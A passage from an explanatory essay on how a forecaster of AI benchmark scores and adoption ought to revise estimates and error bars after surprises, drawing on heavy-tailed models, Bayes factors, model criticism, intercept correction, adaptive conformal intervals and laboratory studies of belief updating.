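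The factor is 1 when z is 1, so a miss of one unit of spread leaves the spreads unchanged. A smaller miss narrows them, and with v = 4, a result exactly on target multiplies them by 0.89. A forecaster who widens after bad misses should also narrow a little after good forecasts, or her intervals will only grow.

Her 90% intervals widen slightly less than the table suggests, because going from 4 to 5 degrees of freedom thins the tails. The interval for business use becomes 1.52 times as wide, not 1.60.

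The recorded benchmark misses come from perhaps three or four separate episodes, so a forecaster who set her error bars by that record would have a v of about 4. Her miss would then be less surprising, because a result at least 3 units above the centre has a chance of about 1 in 50, against 1 in 740 under the normal curve. In *Adding more information can make the variance go up*, Gelman (2011) explains briefly that under a t model with few degrees of freedom, an extreme value is evidence that the variance is high.

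Widening the error bars on every forecast assumes that they all share a single multiplier. *Robust Graphical Modeling with t-Distributions* (2014) describes how one shared random divisor links variables that are otherwise unrelated. Even when the correlation term between two variables is zero, they are not independent, because an extreme value of one raises the variance of the other. If Nora's error bars for business use came from a different method, such as years of survey data on technology adoption, the mathematics miss would not be evidence about them, and she should widen only her benchmark forecasts.

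The best evidence for a shared multiplier comes from Carlini's readers, whose intervals were too narrow on every kind of question. A forecaster with the same tendency has reason to widen her intervals on all kinds of questions after a miss, even though AI forecasters' errors have not all been in the same direction. If she thinks the multiplier is only partly shared, the right spread for business use is between 0.995 and 1.60.

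Orlik and Veldkamp's *Understanding Uncertainty Shocks and the Role of Black Swans* shows how much assuming a normal curve can matter in economic forecasting. They measured how uncertain a forecaster of US output growth should have been at each date, given the data available then. With a model that assumed a normal distribution, uncertainty hardly changed over time. When the forecaster also had to estimate how lopsided the distribution was, uncertainty swung widely, because small changes in that estimate had large effects on the probability of extreme events.

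### Fast progress or slow

Nora may doubt something more specific than her error bars. Suppose she thinks that AI progress is either slow, as her forecasts assumed, or fast, and gives fast progress a 10% chance. A surprise as large as June's has a 40% chance if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow. Before June, the chances of the two combinations were:

fast progress and a surprise: 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.040

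slow progress and a surprise: 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018

Given the surprise, the probability of fast progress is 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.018), or 69%. Odds give the same answer more quickly. The surprise is 20 times as likely if progress is fast as if it isn't, and this ratio, called the Bayes factor, raises her odds from 1:9 to 20:9.

She is now more uncertain. The variance of a yes-or-no question with probability p is p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50%, and Nora's variance has risen from 0.09 to 0.21. Jonathan Rougier, commenting under Cook's post, gives a similar example in which someone is 99% sure that a number comes from a narrow distribution with a high average, and gives 1% to a wide distribution with a low average. A low number makes the wide distribution more credible and leaves the person less certain than before.

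The two-world calculation is only as reliable as the 2% estimate. If surprises of that size had a 10% chance under slow progress, the Bayes factor would be 4 and Nora would end at 31%. If she took the probability from her original bell curve, which gave the June result about 1 chance in 2,000, she would end at 99%. Overconfident error bars thus cause a second mistake by making one odd result look like proof that the world has changed.

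A surprise's effect on another forecast depends on how much that forecast differs between the slow and fast worlds. For example, Nora might expect a coding score of 60% if progress is slow and 78% if it is fast, with a standard deviation of 9 points either way. After the surprise, her overall mean rises from 61.8% to 72.4% and her overall standard deviation grows from 10.5 to 12.3 points. She expects business use of 20% in the slow world and 21% in the fast one, so that forecast rises by just over half a point and its spread hardly changes. Under a shared multiplier, the business forecast would have widened most. The right treatment depends on whether she doubts her judgement in general or is unsure about the speed of AI in particular.

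Surprises can raise uncertainty in other simple models too. Cook shows that when Nora is estimating how often something happens from a series of yes-or-no trials, a success always lowers the variance of her estimate if she had given it at least a one-in-three chance. A less expected success can raise the variance. If she starts with an estimate of 10% and gives it the weight of ten trials, one success raises the standard deviation of her estimate from 0.090 to 0.111.

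*Posterior variance* (Cook, 2026) treats the rate at which events occur as unknown. That rate could describe how often AI solves a famous open problem. Uncertainty about the rate jumps with each event and declines between events.

*The Inherent Nonlinearity in Learning* (Dew-Becker, Giglio and Molavi, 2025) derives a general rule from a model in which people learn continuously from noisy signals. A signal shifts the mean of a belief in proportion to the belief's variance, and shifts the variance in proportion to the third moment, which is the average cubed distance from the mean. The third moment is positive when the longer tail is on the high side, so a surprise in the direction of the longer tail raises uncertainty and a surprise in the other direction lowers it. The paper applies the rule to the stock market, where investors who know that crashes can happen become more uncertain as prices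 fall.

The rule fits Nora's case. When she gives fast progress a 10% chance, it is her long tail, so a fast result makes her less certain. Once she is at 69%, the longer tail is on the slow side, so a second fast result would make her more certain. If that result were a separate surprise of the same strength, it would multiply her odds by 20 again, raising her probability to 98% and lowering the variance to 0.02.

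### Why evidence still narrows uncertainty on average

A surprise can increase a forecast's variance, even though a theorem of probability theory says that new evidence reduces variance on average. That average covers all the results that could have arrived, weighted by their probabilities, and a surprise is just one of them.

In the two-world case the surprise had only a 5.8% chance. The other 94.2% of the time, Nora would have seen an ordinary result and lowered her probability of fast progress from 10% to 6.4%, with a variance of 0.060. Her average variance after June was going to be:

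0.058 × 0.214 + 0.942 × 0.060 = 0.069

Her average variance after the evidence is 0.021 below the 0.090 she started with. That difference equals the variance of her revised probability, which is either 69% or 6.4%, around the original 10%. The variance before the evidence always equals the average variance after it plus the variance of the revised estimate. Since no variance can be negative, the average cannot go up.

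The average variance can also stay the same, though. For a business forecast with no correlation with mathematics and v = 4, the variance starts at 2, in units of its squared spread. It would fall to 1.33 after a mathematics result exactly on target and rise to 4.33 after a miss of 3, but averaged over every possible result, it is still 2. Nora learns from the mathematics test how reliable she is, but on average she learns nothing about business use itself.

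### Why a forecaster should not expect to revise upwards

The same weighted average limits how her probabilities can move. Her chance of fast progress will be 69% with probability 0.058 and 6.4% with probability 0.942, and the average is 10%, exactly where she began. In general, for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the rule its name. It opens with the priest Friedrich Spee's 1631 complaint that witch-hunters took a wicked life as proof of guilt and a virtuous life as proof of a clever disguise. A forecaster makes the same error if she reads a high benchmark score as a sign of fast progress and a low one as a sign that laboratories are hiding their best systems. If a high score raises her probability of fast progress, a low score must lower it.

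A forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of her next revision, but she can't expect her estimate to rise or fall on average. The rule is often stated as a ban on predicting the direction at all, which is right when surprises in either direction are equally likely and equally informative, but too strong in general. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, imagines someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper. She can be 99% sure that the newspaper will raise her confidence to 100%, but the 1% chance of a fall to zero balances that likely one-point rise. Likewise, before June, Nora could predict that she would most probably lower her estimate of fast progress a little, but not that it would rise or fall on average.

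Carlsmith infers from this that nobody should give more than a 1 in x chance that a probability will later become x times as large. Nora's probability rose almost sevenfold, from 10% to 69%, so she should have given that rise at most a 14.5% chance. She gave it 5.8%, which was within the limit.

In practice, this helps a forecaster catch revisions she is putting off. Suppose she gives AI a 10% chance of passing some test by 2028, but thinks there is a 60% chance that a model due in the spring will be strong enough to raise her forecast to 40%. Even if every other outcome lowered it to zero, her expected forecast would be 24%, so she should raise her forecast before the model comes out.

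A string of upward revisions is a warning sign, but it does not prove bad reasoning. If progress is fast, Nora's estimate has a 40% chance of ending June at 69% and a 60% chance of ending at 6.4%, for an average of 31%. An observer who already knew that progress was fast could predict that her estimate would tend to rise, but Nora could not, because she didn't know that. It is suspicious when a forecaster who has seen several rises admits that she expects another and still leaves her estimate unchanged.

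### When an extreme result deserves little weight

So far we have treated the June score as a true measure of AI's ability. But scores also contain noise, which is sometimes extreme, for instance when test problems leak into the training data.

Suppose Nora's uncertainty about the underlying ability and the ordinary noise in the score both have a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is normally distributed, she should move her estimate of ability halfway to the score, so a score 6 units above her forecast raises it by 3. Now suppose 5% of tests go badly wrong and have noise ten times as large. The table shows how her estimate should move.

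| Score above forecast | Shift with ordinary noise only | Chance that the test went wrong | Shift allowing for bad tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6% | 1.41 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 27% | 1.47 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 77% | 0.61 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 98% | 0.12 |

Up to about 4 units, a bigger surprise means a bigger revision. Beyond that, a faulty test is the better explanation, and Nora should revise her forecast less. In 1973 the statistician Philip Dawid worked out when an extreme observation should lose its influence in this way. Roughly, it should when the noise has heavier tails than the forecaster's own distribution. If her distribution has the heavier tails, she should abandon her forecast and follow the result.

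O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution*, review fifty years of this work. When a forecast conflicts with the data, normal models produce a compromise that may disagree with both. Heavy-tailed models usually favor one source and, as the conflict grows, reject the other wholly or partly. They also warn that the proofs cover fairly simple models, not the complicated ones statisticians use in practice.

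A shocking benchmark score may be an outlier, which is a respectable reason to ignore it, but AI forecasters should use this argument sparingly. It is strongest for a single result on a small or leaky test, such as the 15 hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. It is weak once other laboratories reach similar scores on fresh problems, because their results are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. If the score was an outlier, the next clean result should fall back towards the old forecast. After the surprise in Steinhardt's 2022 contest, the next round's forecasts were too low again, so anyone who had dismissed the first round as a fluke would have done badly.

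### Where the correlations could come from

The transfer formula needs a value of r, and the most obvious source is the published scores of AI models on many benchmarks. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare how two tests order the same models, for 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark rank models almost as similarly as two mathematics benchmarks do.

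Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for hidden quantities behind a set of correlations, usually finds one dominant factor in AI benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that one capability number per model predicts its scores well, although some models do better in one field than another.

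Nora needs the correlation between her forecast errors, meaning how far coding tends to depart from her forecast when mathematics does. She should not use 0.79 in her formula, because it means that a model that beats another at mathematics probably beats it at coding too. Much of that comes from newer models being better at everything, which she already built into her forecasts. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own figures, because the models with METR time horizons date from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart in age will rank the same way on almost any test.

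Removing the trend lowers these estimates. Zhu adjusted every benchmark for the models' release dates, and the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the drop could plausibly have been anything from nothing to 33 points. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) adjusted for model size instead, and by Zhu's account the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The 0.6 used for coding above lies between the adjusted and unadjusted figures. A miss of 3 would shift Nora's coding forecast by 13 points at a correlation of 0.48 and by 22 points at 0.79. Her original guess of six points implied a correlation well below 0.48.

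Correlations can also change. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) groups language models by release period and calculates the average correlation among four benchmarks in each period. The average was 0.90 for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 0.43 from September 2024 on, after reasoning models arrived. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. A plausible explanation for it is that reasoning models gained more on tests that reward a long search for an answer, such as MATH, than on tests of recall.

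A common factor also doesn't prove that a gain in one skill causes gains in others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the scores, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. The post finds a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller factor that separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. At the time, the Claude models were strong at agentic computer tasks but weaker at mathematics and vision.

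Nora should use a high correlation between mathematics and coding if the June score came from a better general-purpose model, and a low one if it came from a laboratory that spent heavily on mathematics alone. In the second case, the past correlation between the two benchmarks would mislead her. She can often find out which case applies by checking how the same model scored on other benchmarks.

Business use is harder to assess because no table of model scores includes it. Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work, and they correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. A model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation on these four. But Zhu leaves open whether scores on these set tasks predict performance in real professional work, let alone how many firms will buy the models. The correlation of 0.1 is a judgement. A better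 estimate would come from many years of paired forecast errors on benchmarks and adoption, but very few exist so far.

Not knowing the correlation r can also widen a forecast. Suppose Nora fully trusts her error bars but thinks r for coding is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. After a miss of 3 standard deviations, her coding forecast should shift by either 1.2 or 2.4, and not knowing which adds to its spread. The new spread is 0.98, compared with 0.80 if she knew that r was 0.6. After a miss of 1, it would be 0.80 in either case. So a large surprise leaves her less sure about a related forecast than a small one does.

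## What to do when the forecasting model itself may be wrong

Nora's calculations so far have all used a model she wrote down before June. It included an unknown multiplier for her error bars, and fast progress was one of its two possible worlds. But a miss can also mean that she left something out of the model. The rules for updating probabilities don't cover that case, because they only move probability among possibilities the forecaster has already listed.

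### Why a coherent forecaster never recalibrates

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a forecaster who states a median each day for the next day's highest temperature, meaning the figure he thinks it has an even chance of exceeding. Suppose that over 100 days, 80% of the temperatures are above his medians. By his own forecasts, the chance of that is less than one in a billion, so it seems obvious that he should raise his next median.

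The laws of probability give a forecaster whose medians have repeatedly been too low no reason to doubt his model. Each median took account of everything he knew that day, including how often he had been too low. He therefore believed the chance of exceeding it was one half whatever his record, which makes the results independent coin flips by his own probabilities. Dawid proved a general version of this. Suppose days are selected using only information available the day before, such as the days on which a forecaster gave rain a 30% chance. If the forecaster is coherent, meaning that nobody could build a set of bets from his probabilities that he is sure to lose, he must be certain that the frequency of rain on the selected days will approach his average forecast for them as their number grows.

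Suppose it rained on only 20% of the days for which a forecaster said 30%. An obvious fix is for him to say 20% whenever he is inclined to say 30%. Dawid objected that this gives one event two probabilities. That would be fine if the forecaster had settled on 30% before he saw his record and on 20% afterwards, but he had already seen the record when he arrived at 30%.

The theorem implies that a coherent forecaster is certain he will turn out calibrated, so he gives zero probability to a permanently bad record, which can plainly happen. Dawid thought that nobody should give a real possibility zero probability, and this conflict made him less confident in coherence as a universal standard. He concluded that a forecaster should treat his own beliefs like a computer program for medical diagnosis, using them while they work and repairing or replacing them when they clearly conflict with results.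 He admitted that the repair is incoherent and doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

In a comment on Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane defended coherence. He argued that a forecaster with a complete set of beliefs has already said how he would respond to every possible history, so a run of misses gives him no reason to change that set. Kadane also granted that nobody could write out such a set, because it would have to anticipate every future discovery and how much each one should count. Nora's model is far less complete than that, so she loses little by correcting it.

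Dawid's puzzle applies most strongly to forecasters who see each result before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed the theorems and found that, without such feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards them as independent. People who fill in an annual survey on AI answer all the questions at once, so they don't get this feedback. A respondent who suspects that the same mistake affects all her answers can coherently expect a bad score, and she can coherently revise her other forecasts after seeing the first few results.

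Dawid asked whether a set of beliefs could correct itself as it went along and so never be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-calibrating priors do not exist* that none can. For any forecasting method, he could construct a world in which it fails, such as one where rain falls on 80% of the days for which the method gives a 30% chance of rain. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) describes a way around this that Foster and Vohra proved in 1998. A forecaster who adds random noise to his forecasts can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, but the noise makes the forecasts less accurate. Benchmark scores don't respond to forecasts in the hostile way Oakes imagined, so his result is a reason to keep checking calibration rather than to give up on forecasting.

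### Testing a model against results it made improbable

George Box's *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) describes science as alternating between estimation and criticism. Estimation means adjusting a model's unknown quantities to fit the data, as Nora did when she raised her probability of fast progress from 10% to 69%. Criticism means checking whether the data could plausibly have come from the model at all.

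*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) illustrates the difference with an example. A scientist wants to know how often a procedure succeeds. She expects 20%, gives that estimate as much weight as data from 20 trials, and plans ten new trials. Before running them, she can calculate the probability of every possible result. The probability of three successes is 17%, so that result would not be cause for concern.

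Suppose instead that eight of the ten trials succeed. In the estimation step, she adds these 8 successes to the 4 that her prior opinion was worth and divides by 30 trials, which gives 40%. The standard deviation of her estimate is 0.088, almost the same as the 0.087 she started with. She is now about as confident in 40% as she was in 20%, although her trials succeeded 80% of the time. In the criticism step, she looks at the probability she gave beforehand to eight or more successes, which was about 1 in 760. Box argues that the updated estimate contains no information about whether the model was adequate, so she has to check that separately. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, recommend using the updated estimate only if this check does not discredit the model.

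Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, explain why more data won't make up for a missing possibility. When every model on the list is false, updating generally concentrates probability on the models that fit least badly, which may be close to the truth or far from it. Nora listed only slow progress and fast progress. If the truth is a single leap followed by a return to the old pace, her calculation will keep dividing probability between two wrong answers.

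She could add a third possibility, "none of the above", but Gelman and Shalizi warn that this is more than a small technical fix. Suppose she gives it 5%, fast progress 10% and slow progress 85%. To update on June's surprise, she needs its probability in a world she can't describe, and she has no way to estimate that. If she guesses 50%, "none of the above" rises to 30%, but if she guesses 2%, it falls to 1.7%.

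Model criticism can reject a model before anyone has a replacement. Gelman and Shalizi's example is Newtonian physics, which had known problems at the start of the twentieth century, before relativity and quantum mechanics. In Gelman's own work on US elections, a model assumed that income affected voting equally in every state. Graphs of the survey answers against the fitted curves showed that it didn't, so his team let the effect vary by state and learned that rich and poor voters differed far more in Mississippi than in Connecticut. After the 2008 election the improved model failed too, and they expanded it again.

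With enough data, a statistician can reject any model in social science, so a failed check is only a reason to look for a pattern in the errors. Nora might find that her misses all came from one laboratory, or from tests where she hadn't extended the trend. She could work out what to add to the model from a pattern like that, but not from the size of a single miss.

Forecasters sometimes identify a possibility and then leave it out of the forecast. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, describes how 43 economists and energy experts met at Stanford in 1980 to forecast oil prices. They ran ten economic models under 12 scenarios, and their report concentrated on one "plausible median case". Under that scenario, the ten models gave a 1986 price of about $39, with a 90% interval of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. The group had allowed for disagreement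 among the models but not for the scenario being wrong, and one of the other 11 scenarios was rather like what happened.

Draper recommends weighting every plausible scenario and model and averaging over them, which usually widens the forecast's range. But forecasters can't average over every possible model. Even for ten yes-or-no outcomes, specifying one of all the possible models takes more than 1,000 numbers, far more than ten results can determine. Draper suggests starting with one model and expanding it in the directions that the context makes plausible.

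### Dropping the model after an unlikely event

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) gives an exact rule for when to abandon a model. An agent has several theories, each with a degree of plausibility, and uses only the most plausible one. When news arrives, she checks the probability that her theory assigned to it. If that probability is above a threshold, she updates within the theory as usual. Otherwise, she updates the plausibility of every theory given the news and adopts whichever is now most plausible.

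In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal. Suppose one of them thought progress was 70% likely to be slow, which would make the medal 2.3% likely, and 30% likely to be fast, which would make it 40% likely. He also forecast whether AI would solve a certain open problem by 2028. The chance was 5% if progress was slow and 40% if it was fast, and he forecast 5% because he considered only the slow case.

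With a threshold of 5%, the gold medal triggers a review:

slow progress: 0.70 × 0.023 = 0.016

fast progress: 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.120

The fast-progress theory now has an 88% probability, so he adopts it outright and his forecast for the open problem jumps from 5% to 40%. If his threshold were 1%, he would keep the slow theory and stay at 5%. A forecaster who had averaged the two theories all along would have moved from 16% to 36% without using a threshold. She would have given the gold medal a 14% chance beforehand. A forecaster who gave it 2.3% either ruled out fast progress almost entirely or left it out of his forecast.

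A review does not always lead to a change of theory. If fast progress had started with a plausibility of 3%, slow progress would still have been the more plausible theory after the review. The superforecaster switches only if fast progress starts above about 5.4%, and just above that point he would move all his forecasts to a theory only slightly more plausible than the one he dropped. Ortoleva's 2010 working paper presents the rule as a realistic description of people who overreact to shocking news, and as a form of bounded rationality, since considering every theory at once takes effort. The rule is cruder advice than averaging, but it gives a forecaster who relied on one theory a way to decide when to reconsider it.

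With a threshold of zero, a forecaster updates in the ordinary way unless something happens that she thought impossible. A higher threshold catches a faulty theory sooner but also triggers more reviews that are due only to bad luck. Someone who correctly gives 2.3% to each of 30 independent events has an even chance of seeing at least one of them happen, so the threshold should apply to the whole record. Nora's June result had a probability of 1 in 2,000, and the chance of at least one such result among 30 forecasts is only 1.5%, so she has good grounds for a review. For a benchmark score, she also needs the probability of a result at least that extreme, as in Box's check, because any exact score is improbable.

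Two other papers bear on Dawid's worry that an incoherent repair might not help. Weinstein's *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (2010) shows that if changes of model are rare, an opponent can only build small sets of bets that the forecaster is sure to lose. This favours a low threshold, which keeps changes rare. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) proves that when the model is wrong, some departures from the standard updating rule do better than the rule. It doesn't show that all of them do, so a forecaster still has to test her repair on later results.

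### How one extreme event changes the odds of the next

A forecaster may learn that extreme results happen more often than she thought without knowing which theory failed. Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran (2015), in *The Tail that Wags the Economy*, studied this kind of learning after the 2008 financial crisis. They measured yearly changes since 1950 in the value of the capital that US companies own, chiefly buildings and equipment, where 1 means no unusual change. Most years were close to 1, but 2008 was 0.93 and 2009 was 0.84.

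The people in the model don't know the true odds of such shocks. They estimate them from a smoothed chart of all past years, without assuming it is a bell curve. On the data up to 2007, the estimated chance of a year below 0.90 was almost zero. Adding 2008 and 2009 raised it to about 2.5%. Simple counting gives a similar answer, since one year in 60 is 1.7%.

The revision lasts because the bad year stays in the data. After thirty quiet years, it would still be one year in 90, or 1.1%. People who believe their new estimate expect it, on average, to stay the same. When Kozlowski and colleagues put these beliefs into a model of the economy, companies borrowed and invested less, and output settled 10.6% below its earlier level. The result over 30 years was almost the same even if no further crisis occurred. If people had assumed a bell curve, the effect would have faded sooner, because every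 ordinary year would have pulled the estimated spread back down.

Nora can do the same with her forecast errors. If June's miss is the only one of its size among 11 benchmark results, her estimate of the chance of another on the next result is about 9%, not 1 in 2,000. Twenty more results without a miss that large would lower it to about 3%. The extra probability belongs only on the high side, where the miss occurred.

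The method treats every result as a draw from the same unchanging distribution. Shocks to the value of capital fit that assumption fairly well, because one year's shock is little help in predicting the next, but AI progress may not fit it. If progress sped up in 2024, the unsurprising results from before then make another large miss look less likely than it is. A miss caused by leaked test problems makes large misses look too likely, and it stays in the record for years unless she removes it.

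### Adding the last error to the next forecast

After a structural break, which is a lasting change in whatever produces the results, an unchanged forecasting method keeps missing by a similar amount. Economic forecasters have a crude remedy called intercept correction, which adds the last error to the next forecast and which they can use without knowing what caused the break. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry, later with Jennifer Castle, studied it as a defence against such breaks.

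Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so she should add the error in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. AI Digest's readers forecast 62% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, and the best score was 82%:

error = ln(0.82/0.18) − ln(0.62/0.38) = 1.52 − 0.49 = 1.03

If their next forecast is 70%, which is 0.85 in log-odds, the corrected figure is 0.85 + 1.03 = 1.88, or about 87%. Adding 20 percentage points instead would give 90%, and would turn a forecast of 85% into an impossible 105%.

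Intercept correction chases noise when the last error was mostly chance. Suppose each error is a constant bias b plus random noise with standard deviation s. The average squared errors are:

without correction: b² + s²

with correction: 2s²

The correction removes the bias but brings the last round's noise into the next forecast, so it helps only if the bias is larger than the typical noise. If there was no bias, the correction doubles the average squared error.

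In AI Digest's survey, correcting one forecast by the error in another could have made it worse. If Cybench had come due first and respondents had applied its error to the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, their forecast would have risen from 88% to 95%, but the best score was 80.9%. Across the four benchmarks in the survey with percentage scores, the errors averaged +0.27 in log-odds and had a standard deviation of 0.68, so the noise was more than twice the bias. Adding the average error would move a forecast of 70% to 75%, not 87%.

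Averaging several errors cancels much of the noise, but the average responds slowly to a recent change in trend because most of its errors predate the change. The last error alone is a better guide when it is several times larger than the usual noise and has a known cause that will persist, such as a new method that every laboratory can copy. In 2022 the error on MATH was 1.9 in log-odds, and the faster progress behind it continued.

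The correction also works better for mechanical forecasts, such as a trend line fitted to earlier scores, than for personal judgement. If Nora has already raised her December forecast because of June's result, adding June's error counts the same evidence twice.

### Widening after a miss and narrowing after hits

Intercept correction moves the centre of a forecast. A rule that changes only the width comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The forecaster picks a target miss rate, such as 10%, and keeps a separate working rate, which she uses to set the width of her next interval. After each result she adjusts it:

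new rate = old rate + step × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 0.10 and a step of 0.05, one miss moves the working rate from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055, so the forecaster gives a 94.5% interval next time. Each hit adds 0.005, so nine hits bring the rate back to 0.10.

Gibbs and Candès set the widths from a record of past errors. Nora has too few recorded errors to do this, so the table uses her bell curve for the new mathematics benchmark, centred on 40%.

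| Misses in a row | Working rate | Next interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 25% to 55% |
| 1 | 0.055 | 22.5% to 57.5% |
| 2 | 0.010 | 16.5% to 63.5% |
| 3 | −0.035 | The whole scale |

Once the rate falls to zero or below, the interval covers every possible outcome. After three misses in a row, Nora's next eight intervals would run from 0% to 100% and so provide no information.

The guarantee follows from this behaviour. An interval that covers everything can't miss, so the working rate can't fall much below zero, and for a similar reason it can't rise much above one. Every miss lowers the rate by 0.045 and every hit raises it by 0.005, so it can stay within those limits over a long run only if about a tenth of the results are misses. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data, so it holds even if AI progress changes speed repeatedly. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily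 swings in share prices. In 2008 a fixed version failed to cover the swings of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive one kept its miss rate near 10%.

The guarantee is weak for short records. With these settings, the actual miss rate can differ from the target by up to 19 divided by the number of forecasts. After 20 forecasts, almost any miss rate is possible. After 100, it can be as high as 29%, and it is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target only after 1,900. The guarantee also applies only to the average over the whole series, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. A forecaster could satisfy it by giving nine intervals that cover every possible outcome and then one that covers none.

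A smaller step makes the intervals steadier but slower to adapt. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 on thousands of trading days, and with that step Nora's intervals would barely widen after a miss. Gibbs and Candès show that the step should be larger where conditions change faster, but a forecaster can't observe how fast the right working rate is changing. They continued the work in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022).

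The rule widens the interval by the same percentage after any miss, whatever its size. Nora's interval ended at 55%, so a score of either 56% or 70% would widen the next one by 17%. The fat-tailed model with v = 4 instead multiplies her spread by 1.17 for a miss just outside the interval and by 1.61 for a miss of 3 standard deviations. The rule also doesn't move the centre, so she should correct any bias first and use the rule for the remaining errors.

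She must also decide which forecasts share a working rate. If each type of question has its own rate, the June miss would widen only her mathematics forecasts, and her business forecast would stay at 14% to 26%. If all types share one rate, the business forecast would widen to 13% to 27%. The shared multiplier involves the same choice between local and general widening.

If a forecaster tracks a separate miss rate for each kind of question, each rate adjusts slowly. After one miss on a mathematics benchmark that she forecasts once a year, she would need nine years of hits to bring that rate down to the 10% target. A pooled rate adjusts faster but can hide opposite errors. If a third of her forecasts concern benchmarks and miss 30% of the time, and the rest never miss, the pooled miss rate is 10%, although her benchmark intervals are too narrow and the others are too wide.

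Pooling also goes wrong when several misses have the same cause. If a single new model caused three misses, every interval would widen to cover the whole scale. If Nora counts the three as one miss, the rate moves to 0.055 instead.

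## Laboratory evidence on how people revise their beliefs

A rule for revising forecasts only helps people who follow it, and most people revise by feel. In a laboratory, researchers can create the evidence themselves, so they can compare how far people's beliefs move with how far they should. People nearly always revise in the right direction, but they tend to revise too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. On some tasks they overreact to strong evidence too, and those tasks resemble AI forecasting in several ways.

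### Cards from two decks

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people revise their beliefs using bags of poker chips, urns of coloured balls and decks of cards. A participant knows what each container holds, sees one item drawn from a container she can't identify, and says how likely it is to have come from each one. In most of these experiments, participants revised their beliefs less than the evidence warranted. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, pointed out that nearly all the earlier experiments had used fairly strong evidence, and tested weaker evidence as well.

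In one online experiment, 500 people judged which of two decks a card came from. The green deck held more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck had the proportions reversed. A computer picked a deck at random and revealed one card from it, and participants estimated the chance that it came from each deck. Accurate answers raised their chance of a $100 bonus. Each person did this 12 times with different decks. When the evidence was weakest, 50.5% of the green deck were spades, so a spade had a Bayes factor of 1.02 in favour of green. When it was strongest, 95% were spades, and the Bayes factor was about 20.

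Measured by the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, participants treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong as it was. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a Bayes factor of about 1.8, which corresponds to a deck with 64% of its cards in one suit. The overreaction to weak evidence wasn't just a habit of always changing their estimates, because 96% of participants correctly stayed at 50% when the two decks were identical and the card was uninformative.

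One assumption explains both errors. People can tell which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Someone with a rough guess does well to pull it towards the strength she would expect before looking closely. That raises her reading of weak evidence and lowers her reading of strong evidence. Suppose that, on a log scale, true strengths vary with variance s and her guesses contain noise with variance n. The best weight to put on the guess is then s / (s + n), and her average reading follows a simple curve:

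perceived strength = k × (true strength)^β

Here β is the weight on the guess, and k reflects the strength she expected. Augenblick and colleagues estimated k at 0.88 and β at 0.76, which implies that the variance of the noise in people's guesses was about a third of the variance of the true strengths.

In this account, underreacting to strong evidence is a reasonable response to not knowing how strong it is. People with better estimates of its strength should therefore come closer to the correct answer, and they did: the bias was larger among people who gave more erratic answers or scored lower on a short reasoning test. A forecaster who calculates a Bayes factor doesn't have to judge the strength of the evidence by feel, but she still has to guess the two probabilities used to calculate it.

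### Revising after a Bayes factor of 20

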